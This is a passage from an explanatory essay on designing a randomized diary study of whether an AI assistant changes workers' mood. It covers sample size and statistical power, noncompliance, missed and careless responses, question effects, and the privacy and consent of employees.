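The early teams have 200 handlers, each studied for ten days, with a daily draw that gives both conditions equal odds (*p* = 0.5). If a handler's mood varies between days with a standard deviation of 1, and the effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.3, the variance of the estimated effect is (0.09 + 1 ÷ 2.5) ÷ 200 = 0.00245. The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.05. The study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.14 standard deviations of day-to-day mood.

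In Hai and colleagues' hotel diary, 0.14 standard deviations would be about 0.08 points of alienation. The gap on days of heavy AI use was 0.13 points, so a study of this size would probably detect it if AI caused it.

| Handlers | Days each | Standard error | Smallest effect it can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.070 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.049 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.038 | 0.11 |
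| 400 | 10 | 0.035 | 0.10 |

Doubling the number of handlers helps more than doubling the days, although both require 4,000 diary entries. Extra days reduce only the day-to-day noise, while extra people also average out the differences between people. Even with unlimited days, a study of 200 handlers could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.06.

The formula also shows that letting people keep the assistant on most days would make the study only slightly less sensitive. If Marta and her colleagues have it on seven days in ten instead of five, *p*(1 − *p*) falls from 0.25 to 0.21, and the smallest detectable effect rises from 0.14 to 0.15. That is worth accepting if it persuades reluctant people to join.

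If the average effect is +0.14 and individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.3, about a third of handlers feel worse with the assistant.

Ten days of data are too few to tell each handler whether the assistant suits her, because her own estimate has a standard error of 0.63. A better estimate also uses the other handlers' data, as Yang, Steingrimsson and Schmid (2021) explain in *Sample size calculations for n-of-1 trials*, which covers trials that give each participant both treatments in random order. With these figures, the better estimate keeps only 18 per cent (0.09 ÷ 0.49) of the gap between a person's own result and the average. If Marta's diary shows a gain of 1.0 and the average is 0.14, the best guess for her is about 0.3. Finding out which kinds of people benefit takes far more data. Sonnentag and colleagues consider it rather unrealistic with 150 participants or fewer,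 and suggest that several research groups pool their samples.

All these figures assume that handlers follow their random assignment. If a quarter of them ignore it, as happened in both groups of the Copilot trial, 75 per cent use the assistant on days assigned to it and 25 per cent use it on the other days. The difference in use is then 50 percentage points instead of 100, so an effect of 0.14 shrinks to 0.07. Detecting an effect half as large requires half the standard error, and so about four times as many handlers, 800 instead of 200.

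The researchers can correct the estimated effect by dividing it by the difference in use, which gives 0.07 ÷ 0.5 = 0.14 again. The margin of error doubles too, so the correction doesn't make up for the missing 600 people. It also assumes that the draw affects mood only through use of the assistant, but a handler who resents the ban and breaks it may be in a bad mood because of the ban.

### Prompts that people miss

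Participants in this kind of study answer 77 to 79 per cent of prompts on average, according to the two meta-analyses that Sonnentag and colleagues cite. One of them, *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (2021), found lower response rates in studies with more days and more prompts in total, though Sonnentag and colleagues describe the link as small. *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer*, a meta-analysis of 23 studies, found an average response rate of 79 per cent but estimates that the rate in a new study could be anywhere from 49 to 93 per cent.

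If Marta and her colleagues missed 23 per cent of their diaries at random, the smallest detectable effect would rise only from 0.14 to about 0.15. But people don't miss prompts at random. The STRAW participants most often put off answering because of meetings, calls or work that needed concentration, and they responded less before deadlines.

Suppose Marta is hectic for a fifth of her working time, when her tension is 5 out of 6, and calm for the rest, when it is 2. Her true average is 2.6. If she answers 80 per cent of prompts when calm and 40 per cent when hectic, her answers average 2.33. If the assistant then halves her hectic time, her true average falls to 2.3, but the average of her answers falls only to 2.16. The study would record an improvement of 0.17 instead of 0.3, because Marta missed most of the prompts that came when she was hectic.

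Statistical methods for filling in missing answers can't easily fix this, since they would have to estimate what hectic moments were like from calm ones. It is better to collect some information about the missing moments. The evening diary can include a question about the hardest half-hour of the day, and the reconstructed day covers periods when Marta ignored her phone. The researchers should also compare response rates on days with and without the assistant before they compare moods.

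Shorter questionnaires may not raise response rates much. Businelle, Hébert and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Best Practices for Ecological Momentary Assessment*, randomly assigned 411 US adults to 15 or 25 questions per prompt, two or four prompts a day, random or fixed times, and payment per answer or by the share answered. None of these reliably changed the response rate over 28 days, which was 84 per cent overall. But the participants had volunteered through Facebook advertisements and could earn up to $152, and only about a quarter were men. Bouchan and colleagues had a response rate of 63 per cent with about 11 prompts a day and 15 minutes to answer each. People answered the prompts triggered by the wristband more often than the random ones, perhaps because many of the wristband prompts came when they were sitting down.

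Some workers can't take out a phone while working. Correia De Barros, Moutinho and colleagues built a device for workers in a garment factory, where the work is fast and closely controlled (*Design and Evaluation of a Device for Ecological Momentary Assessment*). Eight workers used it during working hours for a week and found it easy to use. A warehouse or a call centre might need something similar, though a week with eight people can't show how many would still be answering after a month.

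Response rates also depend on what researchers count. In *Using Semiautomated WhatsApp Messages for Daily Stress Measurements*, Thielecke, Bakhuys Roozeboom and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot send 210 Dutch workers a few questions at 6 p.m. for ten workdays. The average response rate was 95 per cent, but only because 78 people answered on more days than they had said they worked. When the researchers capped each person at 100 per cent, the average was 85 per cent, falling from 90 in the first week to 79 in the second. The STRAW researchers could not calculate a response rate for the daytime prompts because their app recorded only answered prompts. Marta's study should therefore record every prompt it sends.

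Response rates leave out the people who never joined a study. In an earlier project that Lukan and colleagues describe, about twice as many employees came to the introductory talk as took part, and the main reason for refusing was having to switch to a phone that the project supplied. Those who joined answered 80 per cent of their questionnaires over eight weeks. Using people's own phones avoids that objection, but STRAW participants complained that it drained their batteries.

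Some answers may also be careless. Sonnentag and colleagues cite an analysis that classed 26 per cent of responses as careless or unusually slow, mostly in student samples. Random carelessness hides real effects, since somebody who taps 4 every time appears to feel the same with and without the assistant. The researchers can include an occasional item such as "choose 2 here" and look for people who give identical answers throughout. They can also ask each person a random half of the questions at each prompt, which keeps prompts short without biasing the averages.

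### Answers that change because somebody asks

If survey questions about AI make Marta use the assistant more, the study changes what it measures. Sonnentag and colleagues tested for this in an earlier study of planning by leaving out the planning questions on some days and checking whether people behaved differently. The same test is easy to run with AI because the log records use even on days when the survey doesn't ask about it. Researchers can omit the AI question on a random third of days and check whether handlers open the assistant less often on those days.

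Questionnaires can also change how people answer. People tend to report stronger feelings, particularly bad ones, at the start of a study. According to Sonnentag and colleagues, most studies that checked for a change in average mood over time found none, but people did answer faster, and their answers varied less from day to day. Bouchan and colleagues treated the first two days as practice and analysed only the next seven. Marta's two practice days have the same purpose.

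Practice days may not remove the whole effect of getting used to the questions. Suppose that this effect alone lowers average tension from 3.0 in the burst before the rollout to 2.7 in month 2. A firm that gave everybody the assistant at once would wrongly attribute the 0.3 improvement to the assistant. In this study the waiting teams would show the same fall, so the researchers can subtract it.

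The format of a question affects the answers even more. Thielecke and colleagues asked people about sources of stress in two ways, each for a week. People reported an average of 3.3 sources a day when they answered yes or no to a list of ten, but only 1.3 when they described them in a voice message, although their stress ratings were about the same. A list of possible harms from AI would probably elicit more reports of harm than an open question, so changing the format between bursts could produce a false trend. Open questions are still useful in a pilot because people may mention things missing from the list, as they did with understaffing in the voice messages.

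### Who sees the answers

Marta will be careful about what she reports if she thinks her manager might read it. The researchers should therefore keep the answers, the test scores and the key that connects them to names outside the firm. The firm has to give the researchers its logs, but it should receive no information about individuals in return.

Averages can also reveal one person's answers. Suppose the firm receives a monthly average for each team, and the ten people in Marta's team have an average tension of 3.0. Tomas leaves, and the next month the remaining nine average 2.8. If their own answers haven't changed much, anyone who sees both averages can work out that Tomas had reported about 10 × 3.0 − 9 × 2.8 = 4.8. The firm should get results only for large groups, and only at the end of the study.

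Consent is harder to arrange at work than in a laboratory. In the EU, consent to the use of personal data counts only if people give it freely, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, doubts that employees can usually do so when their employer asks. A handler may agree because refusing would look uncooperative. The researchers should recruit people themselves and never tell managers who has refused. The daily draw makes refusals hard to keep private, because colleagues can see who is working without the assistant. One solution is to let everybody in the early teams take part in the draw, including people who decline the questionnaires.

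Participants also need to be able to stop, and in the WhatsApp study they could end the messages by sending one word. The researchers replaced phone numbers with pseudonyms and deleted the conversations of 17 people whose numbers they couldn't match to a consent form. Somebody had probably passed on the sign-up code. STRAW collected data from participants' phone sensors as well as their answers, and Lukan and colleagues stress that people need to understand what such data reveal about them.

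Participants in these studies were fairly positive about being monitored. The garment workers learned things about themselves from charts of their own answers and suggested giving the device to more colleagues to get a picture of the workforce's wellbeing, though they had doubts about the data's validity. Lukan and colleagues describe an earlier project in which most people thought a service offering insights into their working lives would be useful. The WhatsApp participants were warier about voice messages. Only one of the 170 who answered the final questionnaire considered them the safest format, and some said sending them did not feel anonymous.

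All these people had agreed to take part, so we can learn little from their views about colleagues who refused. They also had not agreed to let a manager read their answers. Marta's study could find out more by giving all the firm's handlers, including those who decline to take part, an anonymous slip on which to write what they would be willing to let the firm know about how they feel at work.
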